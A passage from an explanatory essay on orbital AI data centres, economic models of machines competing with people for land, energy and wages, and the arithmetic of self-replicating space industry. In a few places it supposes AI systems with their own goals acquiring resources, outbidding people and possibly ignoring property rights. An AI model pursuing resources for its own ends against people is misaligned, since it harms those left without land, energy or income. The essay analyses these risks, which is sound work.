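where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε compares the surface with a perfect radiator, and 0.9 is a reasonable value for a good coating. At 50 °C, or 323 kelvin, a satellite that produces 120 kW of heat needs

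A = 120,000 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 323⁴) ≈ 216 square metres.

A flat panel radiating from both faces would need half that, 108 square metres. According to Kenney, AI1 will have 110 square metres of radiators. The design is physically plausible if both faces radiate, although sunlight and warmth from Earth would add to the heat the panel must shed. A two-sided panel would need 159 square metres at 20 °C but only 76 at 80 °C, so chips that tolerate more heat reduce launch weight.

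Tokos cites a calculation that a single orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square metres) of radiators. At AI1's ratio, this area would cool about 220 megawatts of computing, so the centre would be very large, and the size of its radiators is not evidence that cooling is impossible. Dividing the centre among many satellites would not reduce the total radiator area. A gigawatt would take about 8,300 satellites like AI1, which together would have nearly a square kilometre of radiators. Griessel (2026) reports in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* that Musk dismisses the problem by pointing to the 10,000 Starlink satellites that already shed their heat. However, Google estimates that a Starlink v2 mini generates about 28 kW, less than a quarter of AI1's average, and the GAO considers cooling on the scale of a large data centre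 unproven.

### Radiation and links between satellites

Permanent radiation damage in orbit looks manageable for the Google AI chip that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested in a proton beam. They expect a shielded chip in their chosen orbit to absorb about 150 rads a year (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), or 750 over five years. The chip's memory became unreliable after 2,000 rads, but one chip kept running other workloads up to 15,000, the highest dose they tried.

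Silent errors, in which radiation changes a result without any warning, are harder to deal with. They occurred about once per 17 rads, which would mean about nine a year for each chip. A user asking a model for an answer would rarely notice one, but training a large model takes thousands of chips working on one calculation for weeks. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce an error about every six minutes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave the effect on training to further study.

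Training also needs very fast connections between chips. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, and Google wants about 10,000. It proposes flying the satellites close together, because a laser beam spreads out and the received power falls with the square of the distance. In an example cluster of 81 satellites with a one-kilometre radius, neighbours would be 100 to 200 metres apart. A short-range bench test reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) instead describes building solar cells, chips and radiators into the panels of a single satellite and connecting them with half-metre copper links.

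The example layout in SpaceX's filing, a clue to the company's plans, puts 11,131 satellites in a single sun-synchronous orbit at about 725 kilometres. If evenly spaced, they would be about four kilometres apart, well within the range at which Google calculates its fast links would work. In the 30-degree orbits, nearly all the satellites would be over a hundred kilometres from the next one in the same orbit, which is less suitable for linking many chips closely. The Decoder expects that satellites could soon run trained models, either one per satellite or over modest links, but that training the largest models in orbit remains out of reach for now.

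### Replacing ageing hardware

On Earth, a technician can replace a failed chip in a few minutes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this impractical in orbit, so an operator would include spare chips at launch. The GAO warns that data-centre satellites might need replacing more often than other satellites, which would mean more debris and more re-entries into the atmosphere. SpaceX can fit AI1 with chips from any supplier before launch, but this choice doesn't help once a satellite is in orbit and its chips are outdated.

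A million satellites that each last five years would need 200,000 replacements a year. At AI1's power-to-mass ratio, each would weigh about 2.1 tonnes, so SpaceX would have to launch about 430,000 tonnes a year to keep the number steady. That is more than the total mass launched in Google's projection of launch prices falling to $200 per kilogram. Cheap launch and a constellation of this size therefore depend on each other. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues doubt that launch volumes can grow fast enough without demand from large constellations.

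### The projects in December 2026

On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's constellation, now called Starmind, subject to conditions. The company plans to launch the first satellites in the third quarter of 2027, Mediasat reports, and it wants its Texas factory to reach substantial production by the end of that year. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that on 1 December Nvidia announced a rack, designed with SpaceX for these satellites, that links 72 of its Rubin chips and takes up a third of the space of the Earth version. Starship is still in test flights, and the two most recent, in September and November, each put 26 Starlink satellites into orbit. Musk is aiming for 30 flights a day by 2030, compared with SpaceX's record of 165 in a year, all with the smaller Falcon 9.

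Google and Starcloud, a start-up building satellites with AI chips, have each launched experimental satellites. Blue Origin has announced plans for a constellation, and Cowboy Space wants to build one of 20,000 satellites. The GAO reports further projects in China, the European Union and Japan. *To ODC or Not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026) lists a Chinese company, Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology, alongside the American firms. Nobody has yet operated an orbital data centre near the scale of a large one on Earth.

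### Scarcities that orbit eases and creates

If all of SpaceX's million satellites matched AI1, they would use 120 GW, about twice the 55 GW that all data centres averaged in 2025 and slightly more than the IEA projects for 2030. The real figure could be lower, because about half the satellites in SpaceX's example layout would fly in the 30-degree orbits, where they would spend up to a third of each circuit in Earth's shadow. SpaceX describes the system in its application as a first step towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). But 120 GW is only about 3 parts in 10 quadrillion of the Sun's output, and 0.6 per cent of the energy people use now.

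Computing in orbit runs without grid power, cooling water or building land. That would help a region like PJM if the satellites came soon enough. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 27 GW between 2026 and 2030, which is as much power as 225,000 AI1 satellites would use. The FCC's conditions require only 100,000 satellites by November 2035, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). SpaceX is also building data centres on Earth. Griessel reports that it wants 5 to 10 GW of them by 2027, as much as 42,000 to 83,000 satellites would use. Computing in orbit is therefore unlikely to lower household electricity bills this decade. Even later, firms might use it to add computing without closing any data centres on Earth.

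Moving computing into orbit does not relieve the shortage of chips. The IEA expects the fast memory that AI chips need to remain in short supply until at least the end of 2027, and SpaceX has acknowledged that it cannot get enough chips for its orbital plans. A million satellites, each with one of Nvidia's new racks, would carry 72 million AI chips. With a five-year life, more than 14 million would need replacing each year.

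Launch capacity would become a new bottleneck, with far fewer suppliers than the electricity market. Tokos notes that Starlink's main rivals, OneWeb and Amazon Leo, already depend on SpaceX's rockets, and she warns that AI firms could also depend on SpaceX for computing power. An AI firm that couldn't afford a launch would have to find another provider, since it would have no equivalent of the utility regulator that households can turn to over electricity prices.

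The amount of room in orbit is disputed. About 17,000 satellites are now operating, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. SpaceX told the FCC that its system would occupy only 0.005 per cent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up, a figure it calculated by drawing a tube one kilometre wide around each orbit and adding up the volumes. The arithmetic is right, but volume is a poor measure of crowding because satellites cross one another's paths at several kilometres per second and must avoid collisions. Some orbits are also much more valuable than others. The dawn-dusk orbits have the steadiest sunlight, so other operators want them too. All the satellites in SpaceX's example layout would fly above 600 kilometres, where the FCC requires a further debris plan before the company can launch.

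Radio spectrum is less of a constraint in SpaceX's design, because the satellites would communicate mainly by laser and keep radio as a backup. SpaceX plans to send their results to the ground through Starlink, so some of the demand for spectrum would move to that network.

An orbital data centre also depends on Earth for its hardware. Without repairs or factories in orbit, most satellites in a constellation with a five-year life would stop working within several years of the last launch. An AI system with its own goals that used these satellites would have sunlight for power, but it would still need people's chip factories and rockets to keep running.

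## How markets divide scarce inputs between people and machines

The owners of machines could bid up the prices of land and energy until people who live on wages could not afford them, as in the example of the automated factory that outbids tenants. How far this goes depends on wages relative to the prices of fixed factors, which are inputs such as land whose supply nobody can expand in the period considered. In a competitive market, the wage equals the value that one more worker adds to output, so machines that do the same work affect wages as well as land prices.

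### Wages that follow the price of computers

One early model of such an economy dates from 2001. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, calculates output Y from the level of technology A, labour L, computers M and all other capital K, such as factories and roads:

Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ, with L = H + U.

Each input's exponent shows how much that input contributes to output, so one per cent more labour raises output by α per cent. H is human labour and U is the labour of machines that can do a person's job. The model adds H and U together, so an employer doesn't care which does the work.

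While computers are too expensive to replace people, U is zero and the wage is αY/H, so it rises with output per person. Once machine workers become profitable, investors keep building them until their return falls to that of ordinary computers. With a constant interest rate, the human wage then falls in proportion to the price of computers, which Hanson assumes halves every two years. With parameters he calls conservative, growth rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If these rates lasted for twenty years, an annual wage of $40,000 would fall to $39 while total output grew about eight thousandfold. A person who kept a constant fraction of all capital would become richer by the same factor.

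The collapse in wages depends on customers not caring whether a person or a machine serves them. If they keep spending a fixed share of their income on services that only people can provide, wages rise with output again. In Hanson's example, reserving a small share of work for people lengthens the economy's doubling time only to 27 months. His model also leaves out land. The exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output, as though another input were scarce, but the model gives that input no owner or price.

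### When land is the scarce input

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, start from a similar assumption:

Y = F(K, H + M).

Suppose human and machine labour are interchangeable, so the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of either. In the short run, each added machine worker lowers human wages and raises the return on capital, and capital owners gain exactly what existing workers lose. In the long run, investors build more capital, and the wage can return to its old level. Human workers would then be no poorer than before, even as their share of the growing economy shrinks toward zero.

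That recovery is impossible if production also needs land, because investors cannot build more of it. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that human wages fall in real terms and that the owners of the fixed factor take all the gains. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives a formula that shows how large the effect could be:

Y = Tᵅ (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ.

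T is the fixed factor, Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of human and machine workers, and Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivities. Suppose α is 0.2, so landowners receive a fifth of output, and machines multiply the total supply of effective labour by 1,000. Output and the rent on each hectare both rise about 250-fold, while the human wage falls to a quarter of its old level. A day's wage therefore rents a thousandth as much land as before.

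The drop to a thousandth holds for any value of α, because wages measured in land always fall in proportion to the growth in labour. Wages measured in manufactured goods may fall only a little. A person could therefore afford plenty of electronics and still struggle to pay for food and housing, which need land. Korinek and Stiglitz note that the same can happen even if production needs no land, because rich owners can outbid workers for homes near a city centre.

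A longer-term scenario is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until scarce resources hold it back. In this scenario, the growing population consists of AI systems that act for themselves. At first, their demand is mostly for things that people have little use for, such as silicon, and people benefit from trading with them. As the systems multiply, they bid up the prices of land and energy. The human population could then fall even without starvation, because couples who cannot afford the space and education they want for their children may have fewer of them.

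### AI systems as customers

Standard economics treats people as consumers and machines as equipment. Korinek instead describes both as entities that absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and that supply labour in return. If each member of a group absorbs x, the group's labour supply grows from L in one period to

L′ = G(x) L

in the next, where G is a growth function. The group holds steady when x equals its upkeep, the amount at which G is 1. For a person, upkeep includes food and housing, and for a machine it includes power and spare parts.

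Machines improve people's prospects only if they produce enough relative to their upkeep. With α at 0.2, a machine must produce at least 1.25 times as much per unit of upkeep as a person does, because it also crowds the same land. Above that level, machines can enable the land to support more people than it could without them. People do best when machines receive only their upkeep and people receive their own wages plus all the rent on the land. Korinek points out that this arrangement could describe machines that people own or machines that are free but own nothing.

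If machine productivity keeps growing, both the value of an extra human worker and the number of people fall toward zero, unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that humans keep all the rents by never granting AI systems property rights. The second is that AI systems have no use for any of the fixed factors, such as land, that go into the goods people consume. The third is that AI systems need some good that only human labour can produce. An industry that ran on sunlight in orbit and used no farmland would come close to meeting the second condition, but not if it also used Earth's power, water and metals.

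*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) shows that an economy in which machines produce only for other machines is feasible, so machines may not always need human customers. The model is therefore relevant to AI systems with their own goals, which could acquire resources by trade, as well as to household budgets. However, the result concerns the long run, and Korinek gives no dates. His survival result also requires machine productivity to keep rising until that outcome is reached.

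### Wages when computing can do every job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages, although he assumes that computers will be able to do every useful task. The amount of a task that gets done is

X = L + Q/c,

where L is human labour, Q is the computing devoted to the task and c is the computing needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo assumes that c is finite for every task and that the world's total computing grows without limit. Some tasks are bottlenecks, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing without more of them, and energy production is a likely example. Firms eventually automate all the bottlenecks, though people may keep other work, such as hospitality or crafts.

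A worker whose job computers can also do then earns

W = A × CEU.

Replacing a worker takes a certain amount of computing, measured by the hardest task the worker can do. In jobs that firms leave to humans, people earn less than the value of the extra output this computing could produce, since otherwise firms would profit by automating those jobs. Human work keeps its value because it saves computing, but wages no longer grow with the economy, and labour's share of income tends to zero.

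That limit may be far away, judging by Restrepo's figures. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and the world's computers, using a 2023 estimate, at 10²¹ in total. By that measure, the computers matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Estimates of the long-run maximum go as high as 10⁵⁴, and eight billion human brains would be a negligible part of that total.

He also proves that total wages cannot end up lower than before AI if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way. They could earn their old wages there, so in a competitive economy, employers outside the zone would have to pay them at least as much. Individual workers can still lose, for instance when firms automate the last task that needed their skill. The proof fails if the zone also needs land or energy, because its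 residents would have to pay for them at prices set by the AI economy.

Restrepo expects this failure to have limited effects, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents combined would still rise, so AI could not make people collectively worse off as long as people owned the land. Within a country, this combined income can rise even if tenants lose, provided landlords gain more. Korinek and Stiglitz use much the same logic but make land the binding constraint, and they conclude that wages would fall. The two analyses differ mainly on how scarce land and energy will be and who will own them.

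### A field of crops or a field of panels

About 0.2 hectares of cropland, or 2,000 square metres, feeds one person. Suppose an investor covers half of such a plot with solar panels that are 20 per cent efficient, in a place where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The panels produce

1,000 × 200 × 0.20 = 40,000 watts,

or 40 kilowatts on average. That is about a third of what SpaceX's planned AI satellite would produce. As food, the same plot gives a person about 120 watts.

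Over a year the panels generate about 350,000 kilowatt-hours. Let R be the yearly amount that food production can pay for the use of the plot. Let v be the value of a kilowatt-hour to a data centre and k the cost of supplying it, including panels and batteries but not land. An owner who wants the highest income chooses panels when

v − k > R ÷ 350,000.

| What food production can pay for the plot each year | Margin at which computing outbids it |
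|---|---|
| $80 (an illustrative farm rent of $400 per hectare) | 0.02 cents per kWh |
| $1,000 (a modest food bill, if all of it went to the landowner) | 0.3 cents per kWh |
| $20,000 (a person's whole income) | 5.7 cents per kWh |

At ordinary farm rents, a profit of 0.02 cents per kilowatt-hour would be enough to convert a field to solar panels. If panels took over much farmland, food would become more expensive and farm rents would rise. People on low wages would be the first to lose their share of food, while rich people would eat as before.

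Farmland survives today because equipment costs absorb most of the value of the electricity, deserts and roofs are cheaper sites, and planning rules restrict what owners can build. Data centres' energy needs would also still take up relatively little land. Supplying the 55 gigawatts that all data centres averaged in 2025 would take about 275,000 hectares on this layout, while feeding eight billion people at 0.2 hectares each takes 1.6 billion hectares, nearly 6,000 times as much. Data centre demand would have to double 12 to 13 times to need that whole area. This would take about 55 years at the 2025 growth rate of 17 per cent, or about 19 years at Hanson's doubling time of 18 months. These figures are extrapolations, not forecasts, and they leave out all the other land that builders would probably use first.

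### Comparative advantage

Many economists would object that, because of comparative advantage, people can still find work even when machines are better at everything. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other output to make that good than anyone else does. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applies this principle to AI. In one of Smith's examples, an investor does everything better than his secretary but still employs the secretary because his own hours are limited. AI's hours are not limited in this way, but the supply of computing is, and using it for one job means not using it for another.

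In a hypothetical example, a server can earn $500 an hour designing drugs, or it can do the work of five human tutors, who each earn $20 an hour. Tutoring would earn the server's owner only $100 an hour, so people keep the tutoring jobs. The owner then builds many more servers, until an extra hour of drug design adds only $30. Using a server for tutoring is now profitable if five tutors together earn more than $30 an hour, so competition pushes each tutor's wage down to $6. If still more servers reduced the value of a server-hour to $5, the wage would fall to $1. People would have a comparative advantage in tutoring throughout, but they could not live on that wage if food and shelter cost the equivalent of $3 an hour.

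Korinek makes the same distinction in AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*. He says comparative advantage means both sides can gain from exchange, but it does not guarantee terms good enough to live on. Restrepo adds that the textbook case, in which each of two countries specialises in one good, does not apply when one country is far larger. The large country then makes both goods and sets their relative prices, as the servers do in the tutoring example.

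A commenter on Tabarrok's *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* goes further, arguing that if the resources that keep a person alive could produce more as AI labour, it would make economic sense to use them for that. The secretary doesn't face this problem because the secretary's food can't be used to create a second investor, but the owner of the solar plot can give up one person's food for 40 kilowatts of computing. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's essay, argues more generally that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in conditions so different from those for which economists developed it.

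In a later restatement, Smith explains that good jobs for everyone are possible but not certain, a narrower claim than his critics sometimes suggest. He says one way to keep those jobs is a constraint on AI that does not apply to people, such as a shortage of computing or legal limits on the energy and land that data centres can use. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* similarly argues that people are short of time and AI is short of computing, and that these constraints differ enough to leave work for people.

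Smith's account fits the present decade well, because chips are scarce and firms are competing for them. It becomes less reliable as chip production expands. If machines could make chips from ordinary rock and sunlight, computing would be limited by energy and matter, which people also need. Smith says that energy is not a constraint specific to AI. The remaining protection for people would be legal limits, which depend more on political choice than on comparative advantage.

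### What happened to horses

Critics of the comparative-advantage argument often mention horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the early twentieth century and about 3 million by 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had taken over most of their work. Horses could still pull carts, and presumably people would have hired them all at some price, but for most horses that price no longer covered feed and stabling. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* uses the comparison to argue that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level.

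The figures show that a population can shrink when its work is worth less than its upkeep costs, but not that people would suffer the same fate. Horses owned no land or shares and could not vote, and their owners decided how many to breed. People can also change occupation, and many customers may prefer a human teacher or musician, whereas few travellers insisted on a horse. The analogy fits best for people who own nothing, receive no public support and sell only work that machines do just as well.

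### Bottlenecks and slower growth

Some economists, including Robert Gordon, regard AI as the latest wave in a long process of automation. Korinek and Stiglitz take this view seriously because productivity had grown slowly in the years before they wrote. They cite research suggesting that it can take decades to build the structures and equipment needed to make use of a major labour-saving technology.

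*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, examines how growth and income shares change as machines take over more tasks. A central theme in this line of work is that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back the whole economy. Suppose a product takes ten hours of human work and machines take over nine of them for free. Output per hour of human work can rise at most tenfold, however good the machines become at those nine hours. Until someone automates the remaining hour, the people who do it can earn a lot.

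The economy in Restrepo's model also grows more slowly than the most dramatic forecasts predict. Output grows as fast as computing does, or at a fixed multiple of that rate if AI also does scientific research. If computing is the limiting factor, firms automate tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout the transition. If better algorithms are the limiting factor, pay can fall suddenly in one occupation while it rises sharply in another that firms cannot yet automate.

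Slow growth does not protect everyone, because who gains depends on which input is scarce. If an economy is short of nurses or electricians, their wages rise. If it is short of land, landowners gain, and rents can take a growing share of income even while the economy grows slowly. Korinek and Stiglitz describe such an economy, in which the long-run growth rate depends on how fast people learn to use land better.

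Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* likewise argues that wages will become harder to sustain when technological progress slows, because land and energy then become the main constraints. Its author's guess, which does not come from a model, is that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

### Ownership, taxes and transfers

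If a data centre offers $30,000 a year for the 0.2-hectare plot, an owner can refuse and grow food, or accept and buy food elsewhere, but the offer could force a tenant to leave. Owning shares in AI firms or rights to an energy supply helps in a similar way, because the owner's income rises with demand from machines. In Hanson's model, people can become rich even though their wages fall almost to nothing.

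Keeping a constant fraction of a fast-growing economy takes discipline, though. People who spent all the returns on their shares would own a shrinking part of an economy that grew by 45 per cent a year. Landowners might also sell early because, according to Korinek and Stiglitz, AI systems may be more patient than people and may offer a higher price for land if they can earn more from it. Someone who sold a plot for a million dollars could then see food prices rise a hundredfold.

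One proposal is a kind of human "reservation", in which people hold land and other scarce inputs that the law forbids them to sell to AI systems. Because people use energy up, each person would have a permanent right to a certain amount of it every year. Alternatively, a government could pay everyone an income and regularly adjust it to the prices of these inputs.

Taxes could fund transfers to people who own nothing. A tax on land rents does not reduce the amount of land, so Korinek and Stiglitz argue that it can pay for these transfers without discouraging production. In the example with 1,000 times as much effective labour, land rents come to about 50 times the economy's original output. If the government collected all of this rent and divided it equally, each person's payment would always be enough to rent an equal share of the land, because payments would rise with rents. A fixed cash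 income would rent less land as rents rose.

The tax still requires a government able and willing to collect it from the richest owners in the economy. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* points out that comparative advantage does not determine how the gains are shared, and politics could settle that either way. As Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge, all these protections also assume that AI systems respect property rights, and an AI system with its own goals might not.

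### Supply from space

Energy from space would weaken the competition if machines used it in place of energy from Earth, a possibility Korinek and Stiglitz mention. Putting a data centre in orbit can remove a bidder for a field that would otherwise hold solar panels, although it doesn't create new farmland.

When new supply arrives matters as much as how much eventually arrives. Suppose Earth supplies 120 units of energy, of which people use 100 and machines use 8. At constant prices, the machines' demand doubles every three years. Space industry starts by supplying 1 unit and doubles its output every two years, and machines can use this energy as easily as Earth's. Supply from space catches up with the machines' demand after 18 years, when each reaches 512 units.

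Before then, however, the machines' demand for energy from Earth exceeds the 20 units that people leave unused. The shortage begins after about five years and lasts for more than twelve, with the machines' demand for energy from Earth peaking at 76 units. In a market, the price would rise until some people or machines used less, and people without other income would probably be among the first to cut back. If the two doubling times were reversed, the energy supply from space would never catch up with the machines' demand, and machines would keep competing with people for energy from Earth for as long as supply and demand kept growing at those rates.

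## How replication rates decide who holds the resources

An industry in space can ease competition on Earth only if it doubles in size quickly enough. Its doubling time also determines how much an early starter can claim before anyone else arrives. Both effects depend on how much of its own equipment the industry can make.

### How an industry could copy itself

A self-replicating industry would work as a loop. Excavators dig up rock, and refineries separate it into metals, glass and gases. Workshops shape these into parts, which robots assemble into more excavators, refineries, workshops and robots. Solar panels or reactors power every step, and computers or distant human operators control it. The slowest step limits the whole loop, so adding excavators doesn't speed it up if the workshops already have more metal than they can use.

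A space industry can replicate without any single machine copying itself, which is why Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) avoid the word "self-replicator" in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. In their design, one laboratory on the Moon could make computer chips for robots across the lunar surface, much as a few factories supply the whole world today.

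Such an industry's closure is the share of its own parts, usually by mass, that it can make without outside supply. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, adds that closure must also cover energy and information. The power equipment must generate more energy than it takes to mine and refine the materials and build the equipment. The industry must also store and copy the instructions for every part, and the storage devices take material and energy to make.

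### Why the last few per cent set the pace

A factory that makes 99 per cent of its own mass must still import the other 1 per cent, and the tonnage needed for each doubling grows in proportion to the factory. If a factory of mass M has closure c, the fraction of its mass it can make itself, each doubling requires imports of (1 − c)M. If Earth can supply at most S tonnes a year, the factory can add at most S ÷ (1 − c) tonnes a year, however fast its machines work.

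| Closure | Imports needed to double 1,000 tonnes | Imports needed to double 1 million tonnes | Most the factory can add in a year if Earth supplies 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| 99% | 10 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes |
| 99.99% | 0.1 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 10 million tonnes |

With 99 per cent closure and a doubling time of one year, a 1,000-tonne factory would reach this limit after about seven years. It would then add the same amount every year instead of doubling.

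Chips are the hardest part to replace. They weigh very little, but the machines that make them are heavy and complicated. Metzger and colleagues calculate that launching the chips alone would become too expensive within a few decades of exponential growth. Making them on the Moon removes that limit, but building the chip factory diverts machines and robots from making more of everything else. Rare ingredients pose the same problem. Lunar soil contains only traces of carbon and nitrogen, for instance.

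Ellery proposes replacing chips with vacuum tubes, the glass switches used in early computers, because they need only a few materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass, and much simpler processing. Tubes are bulky, so he would arrange them in analogue circuits that imitate networks of nerve cells. Such circuits might run a mining robot, but today's large AI models need billions of tiny switches. An AI system would probably still need chips to run more copies of itself.

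### Engineering studies of a lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, NASA had engineers and academics study automation in space. Their report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), includes a design for a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon that would copy itself in a year. According to Metzger and colleagues, this mass included 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots and 4 tonnes of robots for assembly and repair. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey, explains that the team assumed 100 tonnes partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much, about the mass of four Apollo lunar landers. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the smallest factory that would work.

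The study's factory chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), proposes an automated plant that people could control and reprogram remotely. Its test for complete closure would require engineers to list every screw, spring and washer in the factory, then show that the factory could make enough of each within the year. The team argued that the factory could plausibly meet this test but did not produce the full list.

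Another plan from that year had a shorter doubling time. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a lunar plant that, together with its first copy, would send 4,700 tons of material into space each year. Six more doublings in under two years, each taking less than four months on average, would raise this to 300,000 tons. That would supply 90 to 96 per cent of the mass of one large solar power satellite a year. This percentage does not measure the factory's closure.

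Metzger and colleagues start with machines that cannot copy themselves. The first shipment weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes five small excavators, eight 3D printers, a metal refinery and three humanoid robots that people operate from Earth. These build cruder machines that are made from poor lunar alloys and weigh 2.5 times as much as the originals. Each generation improves on the one before, which the researchers compare to advancing from eighteenth-century machinery to modern industry in a few decades. Factories on the Moon make 90 per cent of the electronics they need in the third generation, 95 per cent in the fourth, 99 per cent in the fifth and all in the sixth.

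With generations of machines two years apart, landing 41 tonnes on the Moon eventually yields an industry of 40,000 tonnes with as many as 100,000 robots. A slower version needs only 12 tonnes from Earth but ends with 156 tonnes and 60 robots. Once the industry is independent, each set of machines builds up to two more sets a year, so the total can triple annually, doubling about every 7.6 months. Metzger and colleagues calculate that at this rate, the industry's energy use would exceed that of the United States about 11 years after the fifth generation.

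The results depend heavily on a few assumptions. The model's printers make half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed, a generation could take ten years instead of two. If there is enough sunlight to work 40 per cent of the time instead of 70, the final industry is less than a tenth of the size. If the robots work at a third of the speed, keeping to the schedule requires 83 tonnes from Earth. Metzger and colleagues call the model very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the machines and paying their remote operators.

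Launch is no longer the main obstacle. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), a follow-up to this model, calculates that landing 12 to 42 tons on the Moon requires launching 48 to 168 tons to low Earth orbit. One Starship flight could carry that if the rocket reaches its planned capacity of 200 tonnes. The follow-up recommends a human outpost nearby during construction, and estimates that the outpost and construction together would cost less than 30 per cent of the civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station.

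### What engineers have built

RepRap, an open design for a 3D printer, can print many of its own plastic parts. By 2022, Ellery's laboratory had printed most of an electric motor, though its coils were wound from wire. It had also used an earlier printed motor to move two hinged panels into place, and had deposited molten aluminium on silicone plastic, a step towards printing parts from both materials at once. A printer combining these abilities was still under construction, and the laboratory had not printed a vacuum tube. For the mining stage, NASA and its partners tested oxygen-extraction equipment on volcanic soil in Hawaii in 2008 and 2010.

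These are separate steps in the loop, and nobody has joined them into a factory that copies itself from raw rock without human labour or outside parts. Ellery nevertheless described self-replication as a near-term capability in 2025. Today, only the world economy as a whole reproduces all its own equipment, and it relies on billions of people and takes decades to double.

### The arithmetic of a head start

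Suppose two parties start with equal stocks of machines and have the same doubling time D, but one begins earlier by a head start H. At any later time t, the leader has 2^(t/D) times its original stock and the follower has 2^((t − H)/D) times. Dividing one by the other gives the leader's advantage:

2^(H/D).

The ratio stays constant, but the absolute gap doubles every D. The leader's advantage depends on how many doublings fit into the head start. The table shows the effect of starting one year early with 100 tonnes of machinery. The third column gives the leader's share if both parties draw on the same unclaimed material until it runs out.

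| Doubling time | Leader's advantage | Leader's share of a common stock | Time to grow from 100 tonnes to the mass of the asteroid belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.07 times | 52% | 544 years |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% | 54 years |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% | 4.5 years |

No industry would turn the whole belt into machinery, but the last column shows how soon exponential growth would reach a physical limit. If the parties share an open stock, reaching that limit turns the leader's advantage into a permanent difference in holdings. If each has a reserved supply of the same size, the leader stops growing first and the follower catches up a year later. A missing ingredient or a shortage of power also reduces the advantage, because the leader slows down while the follower is still doubling.

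When doubling times differ, the faster grower eventually overtakes. If A starts first with doubling time Dᴀ and B starts H later with a shorter doubling time Dʙ, B draws level at

t = H × Dᴀ ÷ (Dᴀ − Dʙ).

For example, if A doubles every 12 months and B starts a year later but doubles every 10 months, B catches up six years after A began. After that, B's share of the total approaches 100% for as long as both can keep growing at those rates. But if unclaimed resources run out after four years, B will still hold less than A despite its faster replication.

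Metzger and colleagues warn that the first nation to control a self-expanding space industry would have a "perpetual lead" over all others. This holds if later entrants never grow faster and the leader can claim whatever it reaches, but starting first guarantees neither condition.

### How fast could robot industry double?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do. It gives a few weeks as a possible doubling time at the limits of technology.

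| Source | What doubles | Doubling time | Advantage from starting a year early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, on recent history | a country's economic output | about 30 years | 1.02 times |
| Freitas and Gilbreath | lunar factory | 1 year | 2 times |
| Forethought, after AGI | physical capital | about 1 year | 2 times |
| Metzger and colleagues | independent space industry | 7.6 months | 3 times |
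| Space Studies Institute | lunar material sent into space | under 4 months | over 8 times |

Only the first row describes something that has happened. The lunar figures are design assumptions or results of simple models, and Forethought's estimate for the period after AGI is a forecast.

AI could shorten doubling times by redesigning the machines. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI research labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research labour, and that this could lead to a century of technological progress in under ten years. Forethought expects smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Mining and manufacturing involve many such experiments. For example, engineers have to run a new furnace to learn how its lining wears. Some critics of the one-year estimate expect doubling in under three months, because a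 very capable AI system could run thousands of experiments at once and learn more from each. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

### Could one country outgrow the others?

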